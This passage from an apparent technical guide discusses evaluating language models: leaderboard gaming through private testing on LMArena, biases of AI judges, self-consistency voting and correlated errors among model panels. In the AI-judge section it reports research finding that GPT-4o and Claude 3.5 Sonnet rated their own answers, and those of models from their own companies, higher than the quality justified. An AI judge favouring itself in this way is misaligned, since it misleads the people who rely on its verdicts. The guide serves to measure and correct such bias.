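The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect. One passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

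LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions a company tests are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, their ratings would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 ratings would be about 14 points too high on average. Fresh votes after the release would remove that error. If the versions really differ, choosing the top-rated one can raise the company's rating much more, and fresh votes will not remove the gain, because voters do prefer that version. LMArena considers this a benefit, since the public gets the better model. But the chosen version may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters, and a company that tests only one model cannot choose among versions.

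In April 2025, Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Arena, not the version of Llama 4 that people could download. Arena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. When Chen and colleagues corrected for style and tone, the experimental version dropped in the ranking. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the released version, which ranked 260th in November 2026, behind a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

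Arena has since tightened its rules, which it sets out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A company that wants a score published before its model's release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. If a model was tested anonymously, its score stays marked as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after the release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and gives less weight to battles between frequently shown models when it calculates scores.

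Companies can still test several versions privately, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and cap private versions at a fixed number, such as three at a time, but the current rules do neither. A preliminary score therefore deserves extra caution, and even a settled score may belong to the version voters liked best out of many.

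### When an AI is the judge

Human votes arrive slowly, so developers often use a model as the judge. The tester sends the judge a question, one or more answers and a set of instructions. The judge either scores each answer, say from 1 to 10, or picks the better of two. The tester can then count wins against a fixed opponent or fit Bradley-Terry ratings, just as with human votes.

AI judges' verdicts can agree well with human ones. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the pairs where neither called a tie, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Singh and colleagues reported a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena. But a judge that favors long answers will agree with voters who favor them too, so agreement with voters doesn't prove that a judge is accurate.

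AI judges also have biases, and the order of the answers can change their verdict. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 judges on more than 150,000 comparisons and found that the bias depended strongly on how far apart the answers were in quality. Answers of similar quality are the hardest to judge reliably, and most comparisons between leading models are close. In May 2026, Arena found a similar bias in human voters, who favoured the answer on the left in battles that interrupted an ordinary chat, and it added a correction.

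Testers usually correct for the effect of answer order by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped. Suppose a judge prefers A on 60 of 100 questions when A comes first, and on 44 when A comes second. A tester who always put A first would report a lead of 70 Elo points. Averaging the two orders gives A a 52% win rate, which is a lead of 14 points. Some testers count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times, and call everything else a tie.

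Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for their length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) compared a GPT-4 model with itself after telling it to be brief or detailed. Its win rate ranged from 23% to 64%, though it should have stayed near 50%. A statistical correction similar to style control narrowed the range to 42% to 52%.

AI judges may also favour their own answers. This is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) allowed for this by comparing nine AI judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave their own answers higher marks than the quality justified, and also favoured other models from their own companies.

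A tester comparing an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one should therefore use a judge from a third company. A panel of judges can also help if they don't all share the same bias. Even with these precautions, people need to mark a sample of the answers, without seeing the model names or the judge's decisions, to check whether the verdicts are right. The sample should include plenty of close contests and some long, well-formatted answers that are wrong. The judges in these studies are now old, and a newer one may have weaker or different biases, so the tester should repeat the check whenever the judge changes.

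## Voting over several answers from one model

If a harness can take a vote, it does not need a judge to choose between answers. When all the votes come from one model, researchers call this self-consistency.

### How the vote works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Send the same question to the model n times, at a temperature above zero so that the samples can differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each sample and ignore the reasoning.
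3. Group equal answers, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same.
4. Return the answer with the largest group.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They expected different correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. In one of their examples, a 60-mile bike trip has one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the model has to give the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always took the most probable token, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two of its samples reached the correct answer, 25, through different reasoning.

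With 40 samples per question, PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. That model is long out of date, but voting also helped the reasoning models of 2025. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, compared the average score of a single answer with a vote over 512:

| Model | Benchmark | One answer | Vote over 512 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
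| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% |

These tests used only 30 problems each from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, so gpt-oss-120b's gain on AIME is only one or two problems.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per question from two Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8B model matched 51% of the time, compared with 38% with reasoning off. Matching errors can outvote the correct answer, but reasoning also made the models right more often. Averaged over five benchmarks, the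 share of questions where fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%.

Across eight models on MATH-500, voting added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. But the reasoning models had far fewer errors left to fix, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

### Why the most frequent answer may be wrong

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being correct, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are:

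10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to get exactly three and exactly four correct samples. Voting therefore raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 68%, and more votes would take it towards 100%. If each sample had only a 30% chance of being correct, five votes would lower the chance to 16%, and more would take it towards zero. With more votes, the result settles on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

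Most benchmarks contain questions of both kinds. A model with a 60% chance on every question has the same average score as one with a 90% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, but voting affects them in opposite ways:

| Votes | 60% on every question | 90% on half, 30% on half |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 52.5% |
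| No limit | 100% | 50% |

The average score of a single answer therefore cannot predict how much voting will help. A third model that was always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the others would gain nothing from voting.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. With enough votes, the correct answer wins if the other 70% are split equally among seven wrong answers, but loses if 40% of the votes go to the same wrong answer.

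On hard questions, models often repeat the same mistake. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each GPQA-Diamond question from two small models without a reasoning mode. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but the chance fell on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because many losses were small and a few gains were very large. A question the model gets right 10% of the time can lose only 10 points, whereas Qwen gained 66 points on one question.

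A vote also cannot return an answer that is not among the samples. Ma and Zhang gave 150 competition maths questions to three open reasoning models and took 16 samples for each (*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, 2026). The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect way of choosing among them would have left more than half of the errors.

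Asking the same model again rarely helped. Ma and Zhang sampled eight more answers and replaced the original if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When they required seven to agree, they never replaced the original. Having the model write eight programs to solve the problem, and then running them, worked better. When at least six programs had to agree on a new answer, this method corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

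### When more votes lower the score

Taking more samples improves accuracy only in some cases, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also states that accuracy improves monotonically as the number of samples grows. Accuracy can even rise at first and then fall. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* when GPT-3.5 checked 500 claims, with four possible verdicts for each. On one claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so more votes made the wrong result more likely.

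Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the questions into easy ones, where the correct answer is the most frequent, and hard ones, where it is not. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that 60% of the questions are easy, and that a sample has an 85% chance of being correct on an easy question and 40% on a hard one:

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
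| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 70.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The first few votes fix most of the errors on the easy questions. After that there is little left to gain, while the hard questions keep getting worse. If a is the share of easy questions, and p and r are the chances of a correct sample on easy and hard questions, the best number of votes is approximately:

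2 × log[a(2p − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2r))] / log[r(1 − r) / (p(1 − p))]

In this example the formula gives 5.2, so the developer should use five votes. The formula applies when p + r is above 1 and there are enough easy questions for the first extra votes to help, which here means more than 35%. One of the paper's theorems has this last condition reversed, but the version used here follows from the paper's own formula for the effect of adding two votes.

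### Predicting the gain from two samples

Chen and colleagues' formula requires a developer to know how difficult the questions are for the model. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a developer can learn from just two samples per question when the questions are yes-or-no and have known answers.

If a sample has a chance q of being correct on a question, voting over three samples changes that chance by q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is positive when q is between 50% and 100%. One sample per question is enough to estimate the average of q. With a second sample, the share of questions where both are correct estimates the average of q². Together, the two averages indicate how much q varies between questions and set upper and lower limits on the accuracy of voting over three samples.

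The resulting rule is simple. Three votes are certain to beat one if questions with one right sample are more than twice as common as questions with two wrong ones. Applied to the two models that both score 60%, Liu's formulas give:

| Chance of a correct sample | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Possible accuracy with three votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% on every question | 36% | 48% | 16% | 64.8% |
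| 90% on half, 30% on half | 45% | 30% | 25% | 56.3% to 67.5% |

For the first model, 48% is more than twice 16%, so voting must help. For the second, the limits do not show whether three votes would raise or lower the score. The limits are much wider for large numbers of votes. With unlimited votes, the second model's accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, so two samples per question are a poor guide to the accuracy of a hundred votes.

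Two samples per question can also be enough to show that voting isn't worthwhile. Voting over three samples changes the score by at most half the share of questions where exactly one of the two samples is right. For Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature, that share was about 0.6% on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, so three votes could raise the score by less than half a percentage point, even allowing for sampling error.

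In one of Liu's tests, Llama 3.1-8B had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. Liu first drew two answers in each of 6,144 trials. Exactly one answer was right in 2,310 trials, and neither was right in 966. Based on these counts, voting over three answers would gain at least 0.7 points, after allowing for sampling error. When Liu drew a third answer for 1,024 of the trials, the measured gain was 3.2 points.

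A second test, with Phi-4-mini, showed a larger gain of 4.7 points, but it used a very high temperature and randomly changed the wording of the question. Voting over three answers this way scored 81.2%, while a single answer to a fixed, direct prompt scored 84.3% on the same examples. A large gain from voting may therefore mean only that the single answers were worse than they needed to be.

Voting can also reverse a ranking. Phi-4-mini at a high temperature scored 0.9 points below Llama 3.1-8B at a low temperature when each answered once, but 1.0 point above it when each model's answer was chosen by a vote over five. A developer who plans to use voting should compare models using the number of votes planned for deployment.

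Liu's derivation of the limits treats the samples as independent. When a question has more than two possible answers, the lower limit still holds, but the upper one does not, because the correct answer can win without a majority.

### Answers that do not match exactly

Even short answers can be hard to group. Before Althoubi removed replies that the software could not match to an option, one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four choices. Free text is much harder to group, since two correct answers may not share a sentence. Wang and colleagues limited their method to fixed sets of answers, but suggested that it could work on free text if there were a good way to measure whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

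One solution is to group answers by meaning. A model compares each pair and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "It has been open since 1932" belong together. "It opened in the early 1930s" goes in a separate group because it follows from the other two but doesn't imply them. If two samples give 1932, two give 1923 and one gives the early 1930s, this rule produces a tie, while a looser rule that counts the early 1930s with 1932 lets 1932 win by three votes to two.

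Another method, universal self-consistency, skips the grouping. The harness puts all the sampled answers into one prompt and asks the model to choose the one most consistent with the others. This takes only one more request and works for summaries and explanations as well as short answers. However, because the model is judging the answers, their order and length may affect its choice.

The most typical answer may not be the best one. If a model drafts five wedding speeches, four conventional and one original and funny, choosing the most consistent answer will probably rule out the speech the couple would have liked most.

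### Cost and early stopping

Each extra sample usually helps less than the one before but takes just as much computation. Wang and colleagues recommended starting with five or ten samples, which gave most of the benefit in their tests. Large votes take a lot of computation when the model reasons at length. Fu and colleagues report that raising Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% took an additional 511 samples per question and 100 million tokens.

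A harness can use fewer samples without changing the result by stopping as soon as the remaining votes cannot affect it. In a vote over five samples with two possible answers, it can stop when one answer has three votes. This takes 4.1 samples on average if each sample is correct 60% of the time, and 3.3 if each is correct 90% of the time. Voting this way is slower because the harness has to wait for some samples before requesting more.

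Stopping before the result is certain saves more samples. Bahuguna tried a rule that drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise used 64. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule used about 40 samples per question on average, over a third fewer than always using 64, and scored 36.8% instead of 36.9%. It did not avoid the questions where voting made the results worse.

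DeepConf, a method from Fu and colleagues, combines early stopping with a measure of the model's confidence, based on the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. It first completes 16 samples. It cuts off any later sample whose confidence drops too low, and stops sampling once the leading answer has a large enough share of the vote. The method used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than a full vote.

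### Giving some votes more weight

The evidence is mixed on whether counting a model's confident answers more heavily improves the vote. It should help if the model is more confident when it is right. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting answers on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, so weighting could rarely change the result.

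Discarding the least confident samples has a larger effect, but it can lower scores as well as raise them. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of samples with the most confident endings, DeepSeek-8B's score on HMMT 2025 rose from 69.6% to 83.9%, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. The test has 30 problems, so DeepSeek-8B solved about four more and gpt-oss-120b about one fewer.

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each sample off three-quarters of the way through, have the model finish it again, and give more weight to answers that reappear. On the February 2026 HMMT problems, gpt-oss-120b reached the same answer again 88% of the time when its first answer was right and 48% when it was wrong. At these rates, if a question has two possible answers, the correct one can win with just over 35% of the original samples, given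 enough of them.

Across five models and four benchmarks, Iwase and colleagues' method typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than a plain vote to reach the plain vote's best accuracy. Althoubi's negative result does not contradict this, because that study drew its signals from samples the model had already written. Iwase and colleagues have the model generate new text to test each answer, and that text can contain a correct answer that the earlier samples lacked.

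### Agreement as a sign of confidence

The share of samples that agree with the winning answer can also help a user decide which answers to trust and which to check first. In Althoubi's tests of the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a correct answer had higher agreement than a wrong one 92% to 96% of the time. On the other four benchmarks combined, the figure was between 80% and 90%.

Agreement among a model's answers is much less reliable as an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who drew 50 samples per question from three versions of GPT-4.1. On GPQA-Diamond, the largest version gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The mid-sized version was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Some of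 the agreement came from the position of the answer options rather than their content.

The participants wrote their own prompts, and the exact model version was not recorded for any of their results. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and again found that the larger model's answers agreed with each other more often but were no more accurate. These models do not have a separate reasoning mode, so the error rate may not apply to newer models. A developer can measure the error rate for another model by checking how often its high-agreement answers are wrong on questions similar to those it will be asked.

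Agreement between runs may be more useful for deciding when not to answer than for choosing an answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined agents that take several steps to reach an answer. A vote over three runs improved accuracy by no more than 2 points, because an early wrong step often led an agent to the same wrong answer each time. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. That could suit a company whose staff can answer the rest, though those are likely to be the harder questions.

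## Voting across different models and the effect of shared errors

If a model usually gets a question wrong, a vote over its own samples rarely helps. Another model may get the same question right, which is why people give several models one vote each. How much this helps depends on how much the models' mistakes differ.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a jury that decides between two options by majority vote, and it assumes competence and independence. Competence means that each juror has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. Independence means that knowing whether one juror is right does not help predict whether another is. If both assumptions hold, adding jurors two at a time makes the majority more likely to be right, and the majority's probability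 of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

With three jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A majority vote among five such jurors is right 84% of the time, and among fifteen it is right 95% of the time. The jurors need not be equally good. If three models that score 70%, 75% and 82% on two-option questions made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 85% of the time, more often than the best of them.

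Real voters rarely meet the second premise, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) also argue that the two premises are hard to satisfy together. Samples from a single model show why. On any one question the samples are independent, but the model's chance of being right may be below one half. Averaged over an exam, its chance may be well above one half, but then the samples are no longer independent, because a wrong answer suggests that the question is hard and the next answer is more likely to be wrong too. Answers from different models are also dependent if the same questions are hard for all of them.

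### Counting correlated voters

The usual measure of shared errors is the error correlation, r. To calculate it, the tester marks every answer right or wrong and compares two models' marks over many questions. An r of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and an r of 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same questions.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives what this does to a vote. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that a single vote has a variance of p(1 − p). The sum of N votes has N of these variances, plus N(N − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p) each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average vote:

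p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r)

Independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The correlated panel's average is therefore only as steady as that of a smaller independent panel, whose size is the effective number of voters:

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

Fifteen models with an error correlation (r) of 0.5 are equivalent to 15/8, or about 1.9, independent voters. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number of voters can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

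*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the majority's accuracy from the effective number of voters by assuming that the vote count follows a bell curve. For fifteen voters who are each right 70% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the majority's accuracy from 95% to about 72%. The approximation is rough with so few effective voters. For example, it gives 67% for a single voter who is right 70% of the time.

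The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question. It does not fix how often the majority is right, because that also depends on how the errors cluster. Here are two invented panels of three models answering 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Number of questions | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three models right | 34 | 46 |
| One wrong | 54 | 18 |
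| Two wrong | 0 | 36 |
| All three wrong | 12 | 0 |
| **Majority right** | **88** | **64** |

Every model in both panels scores 70%, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.14, so each panel has 2.3 effective voters. Yet voting raises panel A's score by 18 points and lowers panel B's by six.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models in a pool failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all 67 would fail only half as many, even though it allowed for clustered failures.

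The measure also ignores which wrong answer each model gives, although scattered wrong answers are easier to outvote than matching ones.

The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 AI judges counted as about two voters when the task was to match the most common human answer. They were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when the task was to estimate how 100 people's opinions divided.

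### How often models share errors

The broadest evidence comes from multiple-choice leaderboards. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

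Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are far more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. It compares two models' agreement on wrong answers with how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question.

Accuracy itself can also make models look alike. Two independent models that each score 90% are both right on 81% of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the following measure:

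(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that each score 80% on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, they exceed chance by 0.147 out of a possible 0.347, which gives a score of 0.42. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options, not just its final choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups.

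The newest models still share errors. In *FinGREAT* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 of 483 passages wrong on a financial classification task, and 27 of these were the same passages. With independent errors, they would have shared two or three. But for all but two passages, at least one of the 44 models in the study was correct. Models that failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote over 15 models scored below the best of them.

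Three other studies measured error correlation directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers judges that pick the better of two answers, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts on 568 questions.

| Models compared | Average error correlation | Source |
|---|---:|---|
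| Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Leading judges from different companies | 0.42 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
| Gemini judges with one another | 0.40 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
| Leading judges with open-weight judges | 0.07 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 0.77 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items were those people disagreed on most, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. The figure for forecasters is far above the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among people, but that human range comes from earlier research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster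 wrong in the same direction.

The 0.07 may be the most useful number for someone assembling a panel. Among the leading judges, those from different companies were no more independent of each other than several Gemini models were. Adding an open-weight judge did increase independence, but the open-weight judges were also less accurate on that test.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a misconception that is common on the web can end up in all of them. Companies also use similar architectures and methods for teaching models to follow instructions. Some developers train new models on the output of older ones, a practice called distillation, which can pass on the older models' mistakes.

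The evidence is consistent with these explanations but doesn't distinguish between them. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other features. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

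Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer, partly to limit the effect of distillation, and the trend remained. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this training contributes to it. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that changing architecture may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse.

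Some shared errors may come from the test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists shared training, unstated marking conventions and disagreement between the human markers among the possible causes, and concludes that its data cannot separate them. If the answer key is doubtful, a more varied panel will not fix the problem.

### Weighting the votes

The simplest remedy gives better models more weight. For questions with two options, the weight of a model with accuracy x is its log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)). For K options, it is log((K − 1)x/(1 − x)). The harness adds the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that no other rule does better if the models' errors are independent conditional on the right answer.

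On two-option questions, a model with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one with 70% accuracy has a weight of 0.85. Two 70% models therefore cannot outvote one 90% model, so a panel of these three would always return the best model's answer. Two 80% models, with weights of 1.39 each, can outvote the 90% model. The developer needs enough questions with known answers to estimate each model's accuracy, preferably questions similar to those the panel will answer.

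These weights do nothing about shared errors. Five near-identical models with 75% accuracy have a combined weight of 5.5, enough to outvote two unrelated models with 90% accuracy, whose weights come to 4.4. Hierarchical Family Voting, which Bugaud (2026) introduced in *Hidden Clones*, gives each family of related models a single vote:

1. Sort the models into families, such as all versions of Qwen2.5.
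2. Within each family, take a log-odds vote to get one family answer.
3. Measure how often each family's answer is right on labelled questions.
4. Take a second log-odds vote across the families.

The five near-copies now have a weight of about 1.1 and lose.

Bugaud tested family voting on 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the Qwen2.5 family. Error correlation averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. On the 2.5% of questions where the best model was right but the ordinary weighted vote was wrong, family voting scored 26%. The ordinary vote scores zero on these questions by definition, so no other method could do worse. On the much larger group of easy questions, family voting lost 1.5 points. Weighting each group by its size gives an overall loss of about 0.1 points.

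A version that gives strong families extra weight gained 0.5 points on this benchmark but lost 0.6 on another, which requires reading text in images. The Qwen2.5 models were especially good at this, so reducing their influence lowered the score. A milder rule, which reduces the weight of models from large families and raises it for families with a strong member, gained 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three benchmarks. All of these methods need labelled questions to set the weights. Models can be grouped into families by name or by similar errors.

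Ai and colleagues' own methods need no labelled answers, only a large set of questions that every model has answered. They work because agreement contains information about accuracy. If two models with accuracies x and y make independent errors on two-option questions, and A is the share of questions on which they agree, then:

2A − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1)

With three models, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. If the first model agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first model, (2x − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so its accuracy is 90%. The other two models have accuracies of 80% and 70%. The OW-L method fits accuracies to all the agreement rates in this way and then uses log-odds weights. The OW-I method treats the panel's combined answers as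 a provisional answer key.

Shared errors can make this calculation badly wrong. For example, the second and third models might be near-copies that are each 70% accurate and agree on 95% of questions, while the first is still 90% accurate and agrees with each of them on 66%. The equations would then estimate the copies' accuracy at 97% and the best model's at 67%. Ai and colleagues' panels did not fail this way. With four models on MMLU, both methods scored 90.4%, against 89.3% for a plain vote. Both also beat the plain vote with eight models, two from each of four families, but each pair combined a stronger model with a weaker one, so the two were probably far from identical.

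*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes weights that directly penalise models for depending on one another, which beat a plain vote in a test with three judges. However, any weighting has limits. Kohli's panel scored 72%, while a simulation of independent judges with similar error rates scored about 94%. Across Kohli's tests, accuracy weights and another established method closed at most 11% of such gaps between real and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers.

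### Choosing the panel

If weights cannot make up for shared errors, the developer can try to choose models that share fewer of them. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that picking the most accurate models is best when errors are independent. When they are not, there is a floor below which the error cannot fall. If every model has accuracy a and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the floor is:

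Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Whether each model errs depends on a hidden, normally distributed score, and ρ is the correlation between these scores, which is different from the r used above. If each model is 80% accurate and ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of models, combined in the best possible way, would be wrong 12% of the time.

Their selection method starts with the single most informative model. It then estimates how much each remaining model's answer would reduce uncertainty about the truth, given the answers of the models already chosen. It adds the model that would reduce uncertainty most and repeats until the panel is full. To combine the answers, it picks the verdict that was most often right for that exact pattern of votes.

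Turkmen and colleagues tried this with 12 models on true-or-false statements made from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The five models chosen by the information method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The top four models in the accuracy ranking were all from OpenAI, whereas the information method selected two from OpenAI and then Qwen, Kimi and Gemini models. The gain is small, and the best model alone had an error rate of about 16.9%.

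This method needs the most labelled data. Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of their 8,366 statements to estimate the probabilities and tested the method on the rest. Five models can produce only 32 patterns of true-or-false votes, but twelve can produce 4,096, many of which rarely appear in the labelled set. The error rate rose again when the panel included all twelve models.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) gives a reason not to skip the labels and simply choose models that disagree a lot. Kim examined 31,900 panels of two to four models and found that one diversity measure, the share of questions that two models do not both get right, was almost the same thing as low accuracy. A panel can score well on it just by containing weak models. After Kim allowed for accuracy, panels with more shared errors gained less from voting, but the effect was modest.

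Small changes to an accurate panel may be a better approach. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. In all eight cases they found a more varied panel that was also 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. They chose panels by their scores on the same 1,000 items, so some of that gain is probably luck.

### Why a good panel can look divided

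A user who sees the individual votes may distrust a panel that is working well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often this should happen when Condorcet's premises hold. They call a panel visibly split if each side has at least two votes, so a lone dissenter does not count. With K advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a split is:

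1 − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q)

The two subtracted terms are the chance that at most one adviser is wrong and the chance that at most one is right.

| Advisers | Majority right, 70% accuracy | Visible split, 70% accuracy | Majority right, 90% accuracy | Visible split, 90% accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 84% | 44% | 99.1% | 8% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 99.9% | 23% |
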